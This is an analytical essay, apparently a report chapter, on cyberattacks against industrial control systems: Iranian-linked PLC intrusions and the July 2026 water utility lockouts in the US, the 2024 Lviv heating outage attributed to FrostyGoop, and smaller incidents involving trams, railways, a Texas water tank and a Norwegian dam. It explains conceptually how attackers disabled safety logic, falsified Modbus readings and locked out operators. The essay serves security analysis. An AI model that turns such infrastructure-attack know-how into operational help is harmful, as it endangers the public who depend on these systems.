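In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (7 April 2026), the FBI, CISA and four other American agencies warned that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer, sells these controllers under the Allen-Bradley name. The attackers rented servers outside the United States, ran Rockwell's programming software on them and connected to exposed controllers much as a maintenance engineer would.

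The attackers copied the project files, which hold the controller's program and configuration, and altered the data on operator screens and on SCADA displays, which staff use to monitor several sites at once. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. A few had their operations disrupted and lost money.

The attackers needed little ingenuity to get in. The agencies describe the victims' controllers as misconfigured and poorly protected. In *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, the security company Tenable adds that Iranian-affiliated attackers had used a critical weakness in Rockwell's Logix controllers before CISA put it on its list of exploited flaws in March. The weakness lets an intruder bypass the login check, and Rockwell has no patch for it.

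The attackers did more with this access than the CyberAv3ngers had done in 2023. On 22 July, the FBI and CISA updated the advisory, adding controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens to the list of targets. The agencies had also found that the attackers changed or deleted parts of the programs they had copied. At one victim, whose industry the agencies do not name, the attackers loaded a modified program that kept the logic for running the downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also report that changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning. They mention no resulting injuries or broken machines.

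Making such a change requires more understanding than wiping the controller, because somebody has to read the program and recognise which instructions keep the process safe. If the program's parts have names, a competent PLC programmer can find the high-pressure shutdown from its label without being able to calculate what the pressure would do. The task is far harder when the names are missing, as Green and colleagues found can happen with copies taken directly from a controller.

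The attackers in this campaign learned from the controller itself, which shows a weakness in Assante and Lee's account, where attackers on exposed controllers skip the stage of learning. The controller's program is an engineering document, and the attackers could download it through the same connection they later used to change it. The bottleneck claim assumes that access is plentiful, that knowledge is scarce, and that the two are separate. If easy access also supplies some of the knowledge, that knowledge is less scarce than the claim implies.

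A PLC program supplies only some of the knowledge needed to damage a plant. It doesn't list the plant's independent protections, and changing the program leaves them working. As with the relays in Kyiv, removing a safeguard causes no damage unless the process also leaves its safe range. The public evidence doesn't show whether the attackers had a plan to push the process out of that range, or whether the victim had any independent protection.

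### The July 2026 attacks

Four days after the agencies updated their warning, intruders hit the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had communication failures at two water towers and several wastewater lift stations, which pump sewage uphill, and ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated control but kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

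Some accounts exaggerated the attacks' effects. The National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) describes requests to save water and a switch to manual operation, which do not support its headline. SC Media reported that the Minnesota attacks had prompted boil-water notices, but the security company Cyware states that Minnesota had none. Cyware's account fits better with the state's announcement on 28 July that it knew of no active request for residents to change how they used their drinking water. Braham may have withdrawn its appeal to save water by then, so the appeal need not contradict the announcement. The state's technology agency said that it was still working out how many of the 30 systems had suffered any operational disruption.

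The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. On 1 August, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (Scripps News, 2026) reported attacks on nine systems in Michigan, all of which an official said were operating "safely". The town of Childersburg, Alabama, confirmed an attack that had not interrupted its service. By late August, CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* (Kovacs, 2026). That figure counts targeted systems, which did not necessarily lose any function.

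In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency report that attackers reached two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. The address change stops the rest of the control system from finding the controller, and the password keeps out engineers who connect to it directly. Utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases lost its function. The effects reported to the FBI included loss of pressure and flooding. At least one organisation also found that somebody had modified the controller programs at several of its sites, but the agencies don't say what the changes would have done.

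CISA (2026) issued its own alert on the same day, 30 July, saying that the lockouts had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and that the attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes. In many cases they got in through cellular modems that an operator, vendor or contractor had installed for remote access to distant pumps. Such a modem may not appear in the utility's records, and an ordinary network scan may miss it, which helps explain why even utilities with mature security programmes had reason to worry.

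The attackers probably didn't need a software flaw. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, which summarises a study by the security company Securin, reports that they exploited no conventional vulnerability and that the attacks affected at least 12 states. Securin found 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers still reachable online on 17 November, almost four months after the attacks.

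#### Attribution

The federal notices of 30 July do not name a country or group, and Minnesota investigators could not at first tell whether a single actor was behind all the incidents in the state. *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Tenable's researchers suspected CyberAv3ngers because of the timing and because the group had previously targeted small water utilities. The Minnesota Fusion Center, an intelligence-sharing office, pointed to Iran-affiliated actors in an alert. Cyware, relaying reporting by WIRED, described the alert as the first official document to make that connection and said some researchers considered another group, Handala, a plausible alternative. In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups as suspects. No government appears to have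 formally attributed the July attacks by late November.

There is little evidence that the July attacks continued the spring campaign. The spring attackers mainly targeted different Rockwell models, and they copied programs and falsified displays, which suits somebody who wants to stay unnoticed for a while. The July attackers locked staff out, which staff would notice at once. One organisation could have carried out both, perhaps with different teams, or a second group could have read the warning of 22 July and searched for any exposed controllers it could find.

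### Why a lost controller can lead to a boil-water notice

None of the agencies reports that the July attackers changed the dose of chlorine or any other chemical. Boil-water notices followed because utilities rely on pressure as well as chemicals to keep water safe.

Clean water leaks out through cracks in water pipes while the pressure inside is higher than outside. If the pressure falls far enough, the flow can reverse and, as the FBI and EPA point out, untreated groundwater can seep in. Georgia's environmental regulator recommends a minimum of 20 pounds per square inch, enough to push water about 14 metres up a pipe. Below that level, a utility can't assume that tap water is still clean, so it tells people to boil it.

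The changed address probably lowered the pressure by affecting the pumps. In many systems, a controller at the pumping station receives the water level in a distant tower from another controller, and starts or stops the pumps accordingly. If the two can no longer communicate, the result depends on how an engineer programmed the pump controller years earlier. It may stop the pumps, so that the tower slowly empties and the pressure drops, or leave them running until the tower overflows, as a tank in Texas did after an intrusion in 2024. A lift station can also flood with sewage if its pumps stop. The FBI and EPA don't explain what caused the pressure losses and floods, but the same change of address could have caused both. The attacker would not have chosen which one occurred, and may not have known which to expect.

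Stored water delays these effects. Suppose a town's tower holds 800 cubic metres and residents use 40 cubic metres an hour on average. If the pumps stop, staff have about 20 hours before the tower is empty, or 40 if residents halve their consumption. Pressure falls before then on high ground and at the far ends of the network. An appeal to save water, like Braham's, gives staff more time to make repairs.

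The best-documented boil-water notice comes from Clayton County, south of Atlanta. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that a pumping station there failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m. WSB-TV reported that morning that the utility had to issue the notice because the pressure had dropped, and that it covered only the north of the county. The utility lifted it on 28 July, after tests had shown the water was safe. Later accounts of the incident mention 250,000 or 300,000 people. The lower figure, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026), is the number of people the utility serves with water, sewerage and drainage. Fewer people than that would have had to boil their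 water.

A boil-water notice lasts much longer than the loss of pressure that caused it. In another case near Atlanta that month, City of East Point (2026) told residents that its notice would stay in force until a certified laboratory had found no coliform bacteria (a sign of contamination), samples across the network contained enough chlorine, and the state had reviewed the results. Laboratories usually have to incubate coliform samples for about a day, so three hours without a pump can mean more than a day of boiling water.

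A burst water main, not a cyberattack, caused East Point's boil-water notice. The pressure fell below the 20-pound minimum on 11 July, workers finished the repair on 12 July, and the city lifted the notice on 13 July, according to Echevarria (2026), in *Notice of Boil Water Advisory Lifted / Canceled*. Four days later, the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026) issued a notice to 47,800 customers because of a power cut at a pumping station. Boil-water notices are thus fairly ordinary, and one that follows an intrusion is evidence that the pressure dropped, not that the attacker did anything sophisticated.

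The same comparison makes it harder to be sure that a cyberattack caused the disruption in Clayton County. Pumping stations fail for many reasons, and the utility at first reported the event only as a failure. It did not announce until August that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption". The date and the type of effect fit the wider campaign, but no published investigation shows what happened to that station's controller.

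### What staff prevented by working by hand

Many pumps have a switch on the motor's control panel that starts them without the PLC. An operator at the panel can read a pressure gauge, start the pump, wait, and turn it off again. The switch still works if the controller's password has been changed. This manual control is a form of independent protection, although a person has to do what is normally automatic.

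According to the FBI and EPA, how severely each utility was affected depended on the model of the controller, the function it supported, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether the utility could switch to manual operation. The attackers had no control over any of these factors. At Aliquippa, crews manually ran a station that two towns depended on for water pressure. In Plymouth, crews ran the lift stations manually to keep sewage from eventually backing up. In Clayton County, crews went out at night and restored pressure in about three hours.

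Manual operation prevented long interruptions of supply and probably some overflows. It is much less certain that staff prevented anything worse, such as the destruction of the plants, because as far as anyone has reported, the attackers had not ordered the pumps to do anything dangerous.

Manual operation also takes a lot of labour. One person can normally watch a dozen sites on a screen, but without the PLCs somebody has to visit each site, day and night, until engineers regain control. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and reviewing every controller can take days or weeks, and that many utilities do not have the staff to do it all at once. The length of the manual period also depends on whether the utility already has a copy of its controller programs. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities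 to Protect OT* (2026), from WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, advises utilities to keep their own copy, because otherwise the contractor may have the only one.

Staff also have to know that something is wrong. A lockout or a slogan on the screen makes an attack obvious and prompts staff to take over at the site, which limits the effects. The spring campaign altered displays, and an operator who sees normal readings and hears no alarm has no reason to drive to the site and take over. A float switch or relief valve protects against that sort of attack better than a capable crew does, because it does not depend on what the screen shows.

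### How much the attackers needed to know

These cases contradict the claim that attackers must understand an industrial process to cause any physical effect. Changing a password and a network address was enough to cause losses of pressure and flooding. Some of the attackers may have known waterworks well, but the method did not require that knowledge.

The claim that physical damage requires specialist knowledge holds up better. Reports of the Unitronics campaign and the July 2026 attacks describe lost control, lost pressure and extra work, and most of the controllers seem to have been recoverable. Flooding might have ruined something, but the FBI and EPA give no details. CISA mentions physical damage only as a possible result of leaving such equipment exposed. The absence of damage is weak evidence that the attackers could not have caused it, since those in 2023 wanted to spread a political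 message and nobody has established what those in July 2026 wanted.

The attackers relied mostly on product knowledge, which here could include how a site's network was arranged. Several victims had similar networks because the same outside companies had installed them, and the FBI and EPA think this may have helped attackers repeat a successful attack on other customers of those companies. How a site connects its controllers is normally plant knowledge, but if one contractor builds the systems for twenty small towns in the same way, an attacker who has worked out one system knows much of how the other nineteen are set up.

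The same reuse could matter more if an attacker wanted to break something. Krotofil and colleagues argued that ten engineers asked to design a talcum powder plant would produce ten different designs. Small waterworks are simpler, and a contractor has good reason to sell the same pump control program to many of them. An intruder who copied such a program from one exposed controller and understood it might find that several other towns used nearly the same one. No public report shows that anyone has done this, but the spring attackers had already started copying programs, and one utility in July found unexplained changes at several sites.

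## The Lviv heating outage of January 2024

The heating outage in the Ukrainian city of Lviv began in the early hours of 23 January 2024, in freezing weather. It affected Sykhiv, a district that The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* puts at around 100,000 people. According to the published investigation, attackers gave heating controllers false temperature readings, and the controllers, working as designed, stopped heating the water. The intruders at American water utilities, by contrast, mostly took control away from the staff.

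The main account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), from the industrial security company Dragos. It draws on details from a cyber security centre within the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and links the outage to FrostyGoop, malware that Dragos found in April 2024, three months after the attack. Other analysts dispute parts of the account, including that link.

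### How a false reading cools a building

A district heating company heats water centrally and pipes it to many buildings. Lviv's system has more than 170 boiler houses and supplies over 7,500 buildings, most of them poorly insulated Soviet-era apartment blocks, according to the Austrian research institute AEE INTEC (2024). In a common arrangement, hot water from the boiler house passes through a heat exchanger at a heating point, often in the basement, and warms a separate loop of water that circulates through the building's radiators. A controller opens or closes a valve to regulate how much heat the loop receives.

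The city's heating utility, Lvivteploenergo, has been modernising this equipment. A loan of up to 20 million euros from the development bank EBRD was meant to pay for improvements including individual heating substations and monitoring systems. The loan may not have paid for the controllers in Sykhiv, but projects like this save fuel by putting a small networked computer in each building.

The setpoint for the heating water usually depends on the weather. Controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, for example, measure the outdoor temperature and adjust the water temperature to match. If the setpoint is 70 °C on a frosty night and the water cools to 60 °C, the controller calculates an offset of 10 degrees and opens the valve until the water is hot enough again.

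Now suppose an intruder makes the controller read 75 °C whatever the true temperature is. The water appears 5 degrees too hot, so the controller closes the valve. The pump keeps circulating the water, which cools through the radiators to 60, 45 and then 30 °C. At 40 degrees below the target, a correct reading would make the controller open the valve fully, but the false reading keeps it shut. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating* describes this effect in Lviv, where the controllers registered cold water as hot, so the water was no longer heated and reached residents' buildings cold.

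In Lviv the false readings themselves caused the harm, whereas Stuxnet used false readings to hide the harm its other commands were doing. An attacker who uses the Lviv method only has to know which way the controller will respond to a false reading, not which combination of valves and pressures is dangerous.

The method also avoids most independent protection. Relief valves and cut-outs guard against too much heat or pressure, but the attackers in Lviv turned the heat off, which those devices do not prevent. A stopped heating system is safe for the machinery but not for the people who depend on it in January.

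### From the router to the controllers

The attackers possibly entered the utility's network on 17 April 2023, through a flaw in a router connected to the internet. Graham and colleagues could not identify the flaw. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes in *FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In* that it had not confirmed this route and that the attackers might have come in through exposed industrial devices.

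On 20 and 26 April the attackers installed a web shell, a hidden program on a server that carries out commands sent from outside. The next entry in the published timeline is seven months later, on 30 November, when they copied the store of account credentials from a Windows system. They copied it again on 14 December. On 22 January 2024 they connected the utility's network to internet addresses in Moscow, and they began the attack late that evening.

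The utility had not properly separated the router, four management servers and the heating controllers from one another. The attackers could therefore send commands straight from their own machines to the controllers, which were ENCO devices made by the Lithuanian company Axis Industries. According to *Cold Reality*, a later set of Dragos slides by O'Meara, Ahlers and Pahl, the attackers first replaced the firmware, the controllers' built-in software, with an older version. This version lacked monitoring functions that the utility used, so the staff could no longer see what the controllers were doing. The attackers then sent commands over Modbus, which normally doesn't check the sender, and the controllers began to report wrong measurements.

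The timing resembles the two-stage attack that Assante and Lee described, in which a long period of espionage precedes the sabotage. However, the timeline doesn't show that the attackers used their nine months of access to study the heating system. It lists an entry, a web shell and stolen credentials, but doesn't mention copied engineering documents or tests on similar equipment. The attackers may have spent those months learning how the heating worked, or they may have waited until winter made their access useful.

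### What the attackers had to know

The steps in the Dragos account drew on different kinds of knowledge, and only the last of them involved the physics of heating.

| Step | What the attackers had to know | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the network and taking credentials | How to break into a router and Windows computers | Ordinary office-network skills |
| Finding the controllers | Which devices on this network ran the heating, and how to reach them | Plant |
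| Replacing the firmware | How this model accepts new software | Product |
| Removing the staff's view | That this utility's monitoring relied on functions missing from the older version | Product and plant, if it was deliberate |
| Sending commands | How to read and write values over Modbus | Protocol |
| Falsifying the measurements | Which stored values affect the readings on this model | Product |
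| Cooling the buildings | That a controller stops heating when its reading is too high | Process comprehension |

The protocol knowledge was the easiest to get. Modbus is an open standard, and FrostyGoop's makers built their tool on a Modbus library that anyone can download. But Modbus identifies values only by number, so an attacker also has to learn which number holds a temperature and which holds a setting. They can do this by reading the manual, experimenting on one of the devices, or watching how the values on a working controller change over time.

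This product knowledge is useful in few places. O'Meara and colleagues counted about 100 ENCO devices exposed to the internet, and Unit 42 found 32, all in Romania or Ukraine. In Lviv, though, it was useful hundreds of times, because the utility ran many small heating points that presumably had much the same controllers and did the same job. An attacker who understood one would know most of what mattered about the others, whereas at a chemical plant he would have had to study each control loop separately.

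The process comprehension in the last row is only the common knowledge that heating shuts off when the thermostat reads too hot. The attackers may have known more, but the outage is not evidence that they did.

#### The firmware change

Mark Graham, the Dragos report's first author, called FrostyGoop "a simple tool" in CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*. The operation around the program looks more accomplished, and the firmware is the best reason to think so. If the attackers chose the older version because it lacked the monitoring functions, they had compared versions of an obscure regional product and knew how this utility supervised its heating points. They also installed it before they tampered with the readings, which is a sensible order for attackers who want to delay the staff's understanding of what is happening.

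The attackers may have needed little knowledge to downgrade the firmware. Axis's *ENCO Control* manual lists updating the software as an ordinary user function, so loading an older version may have taken little more than a copy of the file. The attackers may have had only that version, or they may have found it easier to manipulate and cut off the staff's view of the system by accident. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, says that they downgraded the firmware "in order to impair visibility". But it cites Dragos's report, in which Graham and colleagues say only that the downgrade resulted in a loss of view. Inferring the purpose from the result is circular, and the same reasoning makes the bottleneck claim hard to test.

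According to the manual, the controller can send its user a message when its software changes. If the utility had switched that function on, the software change the attackers made to hide their activity would have triggered messages from controllers across the district, which suggests some carelessness on their part. Graham and colleagues don't mention any such messages.

On balance, the firmware change shows competent knowledge of the product and probably some knowledge of the plant, but not a deeper understanding of heating. What the attackers did to the physical process was simple, but the preparation was not. They had to keep their access for nine months and then change the software on many devices in one night without ruining them, as far as anyone has reported.

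### How many buildings, and for how long

Sources use the figure of 600 for different things. Graham and colleagues use it in one place for the apartment buildings that the facility supplied and in another for the buildings whose heating the attack disrupted. The SBU told The Record that more than 600 "households" had lost heating and hot water. The city council said on the day of the outage that 324 individual heating points had stopped at 2 a.m., according to UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024).

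"Households" probably means buildings here. If the 324 heating points had served only 600 households, each would have heated about two flats, which is implausible in a district of apartment blocks. Two buildings per heating point is plausible, though nobody has published a list that would settle it. Either way, the outage affected a small part of the city's system, since even 600 buildings are only about 8 per cent of the 7,500 that AEE INTEC counts.

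The accounts disagree more seriously about how long the outage lasted. Graham and colleagues describe "a two-day loss of heating to customers" and, elsewhere in the same report, almost two days of remediation. The utility had restarted 175 of the 324 heating points by 9.30 a.m. on 23 January, seven and a half hours after the failure, and expected to have everything working by 9 p.m. Later that day, Kraevskaya reported in *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* that, according to the mayor, the heating was back but only 30 per cent of the hot water supply had been restored.

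The two versions are consistent if "remediation" included restoring the rest of the hot water and repairing the controllers' software, and if "loss of heating" was a careless summary. A utility and a mayor have reason to sound reassuring in wartime, but residents could quickly have contradicted a false count of restarted heating points. Most people in Sykhiv were therefore probably without heat for less than a day, and some went without hot water for longer.

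### The dispute over FrostyGoop

The same objections to the numbers appeared on SCADASEC, a mailing list for industrial security specialists. *FrostyGoop. A calmer look at the Lviv incident*, by the security company Trout, summarises them. Contributors to the list, citing Ukrainian sources, put the recovery at 50 per cent after six hours and 100 per cent after thirteen, which closely matches the council's figures. They also doubted that FrostyGoop or ENCO controllers were involved in the outage. Trout sells equipment that restricts access to industrial networks, and its summary is not always careful. For example, it says that Dragos considers FrostyGoop sophisticated, although Graham publicly called it simple.

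The evidence that the attackers used FrostyGoop is circumstantial. Dragos' *Intelligence Brief* explains that the company found the program in a public malware repository, not on the utility's computers. Its analysts at first thought, with low confidence, that somebody had written it for testing. They changed their minds after learning of an attack that had used Modbus commands against ENCO controllers, because a configuration file found with FrostyGoop contained the address of an ENCO device. Graham and colleagues call the use of FrostyGoop in Lviv an assessment, and it is "likely" in the later slides. News reports and other security companies tend to state this link as fact.

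The configuration file doesn't establish that FrostyGoop was used in Lviv. Unit 42 traced the address in the file to a device in Romania, and the file contained only instructions to read values, not to change them. It does show that somebody with FrostyGoop was interested in ENCO controllers some months before the attack on ENCO controllers in Lviv, which is a notable coincidence because few of these controllers are exposed to the internet.

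The samples were public before the outage. O'Meara and colleagues date the upload to 30 October 2023 and Unit 42 to 10 October. The early date is compatible with the link, because the attackers were already in the network by then and might have been preparing their tools. But it isn't strong evidence for the link, since anyone who downloaded the program in the following three months could have used it. The uploader is unknown, and might have been a victim, an analyst, or the makers checking whether antivirus software would detect it.

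SCADASEC's contributors called FrostyGoop a generic Modbus client, meaning an ordinary program for reading and writing values. That is a fair description of its main function, but somebody also seems to have wanted to hide what it was for. Unit 42 found that FrostyGoop checks whether an analyst is examining it with a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs. A legitimate test program would hardly need this check. A second program, which appeared at about the same time, encrypts the type of file that holds FrostyGoop's instructions, though Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers had used it.

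The objection about the controllers goes further, because it would undermine the explanation of how the heating failed. According to Trout, SCADASEC's contributors thought that ENCO devices mainly collect readings from heat meters and send them to a central server. A device that only reports readings can't shut a valve. However, the manufacturer's manual, Axis' *ENCO Control*, describes the product as both a controller for district heating, hot water and ventilation and a collector of meter data. What the devices did in Sykhiv depends on how the utility had wired them, and no public document shows that.

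The contributors also noted that a search had found no exposed ENCO devices in Lviv. This matters less because, according to Dragos, the attackers reached the controllers through the utility's own network, and a search would not have found a controller behind a router.

### What holds if the attackers never used FrostyGoop

Most of what the Lviv attack shows about the knowledge needed holds whether or not the attackers used FrostyGoop. The investigation of the utility's network revealed the firmware change, the Modbus commands and the false measurements, and Dragos learned of them from the SBU. If the attackers sent their commands with another program, they still needed the same knowledge of the protocol, the product and the site. The attack would then look a little simpler, because plenty of free software can write a value over Modbus.

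Without the Lviv case, FrostyGoop would not be a proven weapon, because there is no other known case of it having a physical effect. Graham and colleagues warn that it could disrupt industry of every kind, since so many devices use Modbus. The program can send the commands, but even in Lviv the attackers had to supply the knowledge of what to write and where.

If ENCO controllers were not involved either, the account of the false readings would be wrong or at least incomplete, and so would most of the table above. The remaining evidence would be the statements made on the day and the SBU's later confirmation that attackers had compromised the utility. On the day, the utility said that hackers had disrupted its system for managing the heat supply, the city counted 324 stopped heating points, and the mayor spoke of a malfunction with suspected outside interference. This is enough to show that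 an intrusion can cut off the heating of a city district, but it shows almost nothing about what the intruders understood.

The Dragos account is still the most likely one. It is specific and consistent with the product's manual, and nobody has published another explanation for why the heating points stopped. Its weakness is that the forensic details come from a single source. Neither Dragos nor the SBU has released the underlying evidence, and the news stories and the MITRE entry repeat the same report, so they don't independently confirm it.

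### Why the outage counts as disruption

As far as the public accounts show, the staff restored the heat without replacing anything. Graham and colleagues say the attackers did not try to destroy the controllers. They probably chose not to, because someone who can load older software onto a controller may well be able to load software that ruins it. If the attackers had ruined 324 controllers, the utility would have had to find replacements in midwinter or run each heating point by hand until they arrived.

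Graham suggested to CyberScoop that the attackers had mainly wanted a psychological effect. Cutting off people's heating would have achieved that, which would explain why the attackers didn't damage equipment. Dragos has not attributed the attack to anyone, and the connection to Moscow is by itself weak evidence of who was responsible, since attackers can rent servers anywhere. But if they aimed to frighten people, we can infer little from the lack of damage about what they could have done.

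The quick repair limited the harm. We can estimate by how much with a simple model in which the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures of an unheated building shrinks by a fixed share every hour. The following figures assume that this share is 2 per cent, that the flats start at 20 °C, and that nobody has another source of heat. They are illustrative, because the reports give the temperature in Lviv only as below zero.

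| Outdoor temperature | Indoors after 13 hours | Indoors after 48 hours | Time until the flats reach 0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 14 °C | 4 to 5 °C | about 80 hours |
| −15 °C | 12 °C | −2 °C | about 42 hours |

The difference between the two accounts of how long the outage lasted therefore matters. The flats would be unpleasantly cold after thirteen hours, but after two days in hard frost the water in the radiators may freeze. Real buildings would mostly cool more slowly than this, because people cook, run electric heaters and give off body heat, but pipes in stairwells, basements and outside walls would freeze well before the living rooms did.

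Water expands as it freezes and can split pipes and radiators, which then flood the building when the ice thaws. If this had happened in Lviv, owners would have had to replace the pipes, and the outage would have become damage under the definition used here without any further action by the attackers. Keeping the heat off in order to burst the pipes would have come close to engineered destruction. It would have required no more process comprehension than the outage did, since it is common knowledge in cold countries that full pipes can burst when they freeze.

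The staff restarted the heating points before the outage could cause damage. To cause damage, the attackers would have had to prevent a restart for two or three days, perhaps by ruining the controllers or by attacking again as soon as the staff had finished. The utility could have responded by draining the pipes before they froze. A frost thermostat that opened the valve without the controller would also have helped, as long as it had its own sensor. Frost protection inside the controller would have been useless if it relied on the falsified reading.

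Cold can harm residents before it damages the pipes. A flat at 12 °C is a hardship for most adults and a danger for infants, the very old and the ill, and many people in Ukraine that winter could not count on having electricity for a heater. Neither Dragos nor the statements UNN carried mention any injuries from the cold in Sykhiv. Even if people had died from the cold, the outage would not count as damage in the sense used here.

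## Trams, water tanks and a dam: amateurs and hacktivists

The hackers in Lviv spent nine months inside a utility's network before they attacked hundreds of controllers in one night. Others have caused physical effects with much simpler methods. A schoolboy derailed trams in Poland, prosecutors suspect a student of halting high-speed trains in Taiwan, and hacktivists have overfilled a water tank in Texas and opened a valve at a Norwegian dam. With tools this simple, the result depended mostly on the site and what the attacker knew about it.

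### The Łódź trams, 2008

In January 2008, police in the Polish city of Łódź said that a 14-year-old boy had turned a television remote control into a device for moving tram points, the movable pieces of rail that guide a tram onto one track or another at a junction. *Hacking Trains* (2008), a Columbia University blog post, infers that the tramway normally controlled its points by infrared signals and that the boy had learned how they were coded.

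Transport staff suspected interference when a driver tried to turn right and his tram went left, according to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*. The rear wagon came off the rails and hit a passing tram. Another derailment injured 12 passengers. The police spokesman said that four trams had derailed and that emergency stops had hurt people on others. The boy confessed to switching the tracks only three times, so either one switch derailed two trams or he admitted to less than he had done. These details are the police's version, which the spokesman gave to The Daily Telegraph.

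If the points move while a tram is crossing them, its front and rear wheels can end up on different tracks, which may be why the rear wagon derailed. Railways commonly have a lock that holds the points still until the whole vehicle has passed. If the points did move under the tram in Łódź, the junction had no such lock or the lock didn't work. The accounts don't list what the tramway had to replace, but a collision and four derailments probably damaged the trams or the track.

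This case is some evidence against the view that knowledge is the bottleneck, since a child with home-made equipment injured at least a dozen people, which no known operation of the Stuxnet or Triton kind has done. But his preparation suggests that an attacker still needs some knowledge. The spokesman, quoted in Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System*, said that the boy had studied the trams and tracks "for a long time" and had used a school exercise book to note the best junctions and the signals to change. Leyden (2008) adds that he had trespassed in tram depots to gather information for building the device. This was a small-scale version of the preparation Assante and Lee expect of a serious attacker.

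The boy therefore had plant knowledge, which he had gathered on foot and recorded in an exercise book. The Łódź case fits the idea that attackers need such knowledge, but it suggests that somebody who lives nearby can get it easily. The boy may not have needed most of it to cause harm. His notes were about where to send trams, and he told the police that he had done it as a prank. The spokesman thought that he had not considered the consequences. If so, he had learned how to redirect a tram, but people were hurt because he had not understood that moving the points at the wrong moment could derail it.

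### The Taiwan rail alarm, April 2026

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026) likens the Łódź case to one on Taiwan's high-speed railway. At 11.23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, the control centre received an emergency alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance worker's handheld radio, and trains made emergency stops. When staff called the sender back, he gave contradictory answers and broke off contact. The railway company found none of its radios missing and went to the police, who detained a 23-year-old student and radio enthusiast surnamed Lin.

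According to a company statement reported by Taipei Times (2026), three trains stopped and normal service resumed at 11.43 p.m., after 20 minutes. Later reports, including Kaspersky's, give four trains and 48 minutes. The 48 minutes may be how late the trains ran, since a train stopped for inspection doesn't recover the lost time when the line reopens. Nobody reported injuries or broken equipment, so the incident counts as disruption rather than physical damage.

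Investigators believe that Lin used radio equipment bought online to imitate one of the railway's handsets. A friend reportedly gave him some of the critical settings for the railway's radio network, according to heise's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*. The railway had apparently not changed those settings in 19 years. Lin's lawyer says Lin sent the alarm by accident, according to daily.dev's *Student hacked Taiwan high-speed rail to trigger emergency brakes*.

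The sender needed detailed knowledge of this one radio network but almost none of trains. The trains stopped because the railway's emergency procedure requires staff to treat such an alarm as real until they know otherwise. The same procedure limited the harm, since a stationary train is in a safe state. To make two trains collide, an attacker would have had to overcome the signalling and the drivers, and a false order to stop makes a collision less likely.

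### A water tank in Texas and a dam in Norway

Hacktivists usually act from much further away. On 18 January 2024, a resident of Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, phoned the city to report an overflowing water tank. Staff found that they had largely lost control of the system, took it offline and called its software supplier, according to Insurance Journal's *Tiny Texas City Repels Russia-Tied Hackers Eyeing Water System* (2024). On the same day, a group calling itself CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR) posted a video that appeared to show somebody operating Muleshoe's controls.

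The intruders had changed the pump settings, and the tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Environmental Finance Center Network's *Practical Engineering Report*. Newser's *In Texas, an Overflowing Water Tower Points to Russia* (2024) puts the loss at tens of thousands of gallons. The two figures are compatible, since losing 20,000 gallons (76 cubic metres) in 45 minutes would take a surplus inflow of about 440 gallons a minute, a plausible rate for a town's pumps. NACWA's *Leaders from area towns discuss cyber attack on water infrastructure systems* (2024) reports that the city manager said within two weeks of the incident that service had continued throughout.

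An intruder can overfill a tank knowing only that water rises while a pump runs. The operator screen usually shows which pump fills which tank. A working float switch would have stopped the pump, so Muleshoe's tank either lacked one or had one that failed. The tank seems to have survived, probably because water tanks normally have an overflow pipe.

Miller (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the attack was one of three on small towns in the area. One of the others, Hale Center, counted 37,000 attempts to log in to its firewall in four days. Muleshoe's supplier also told the city that other nearby communities were having similar problems. As with the Unitronics defacements a few weeks earlier, the attackers seem to have been looking for any system they could get into rather than targeting one town.

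The web page that controlled the valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, Norway, had a weak password, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). On 7 April 2025, intruders opened the valve fully, and it released about 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone noticed. The total was about 7.2 million litres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools.

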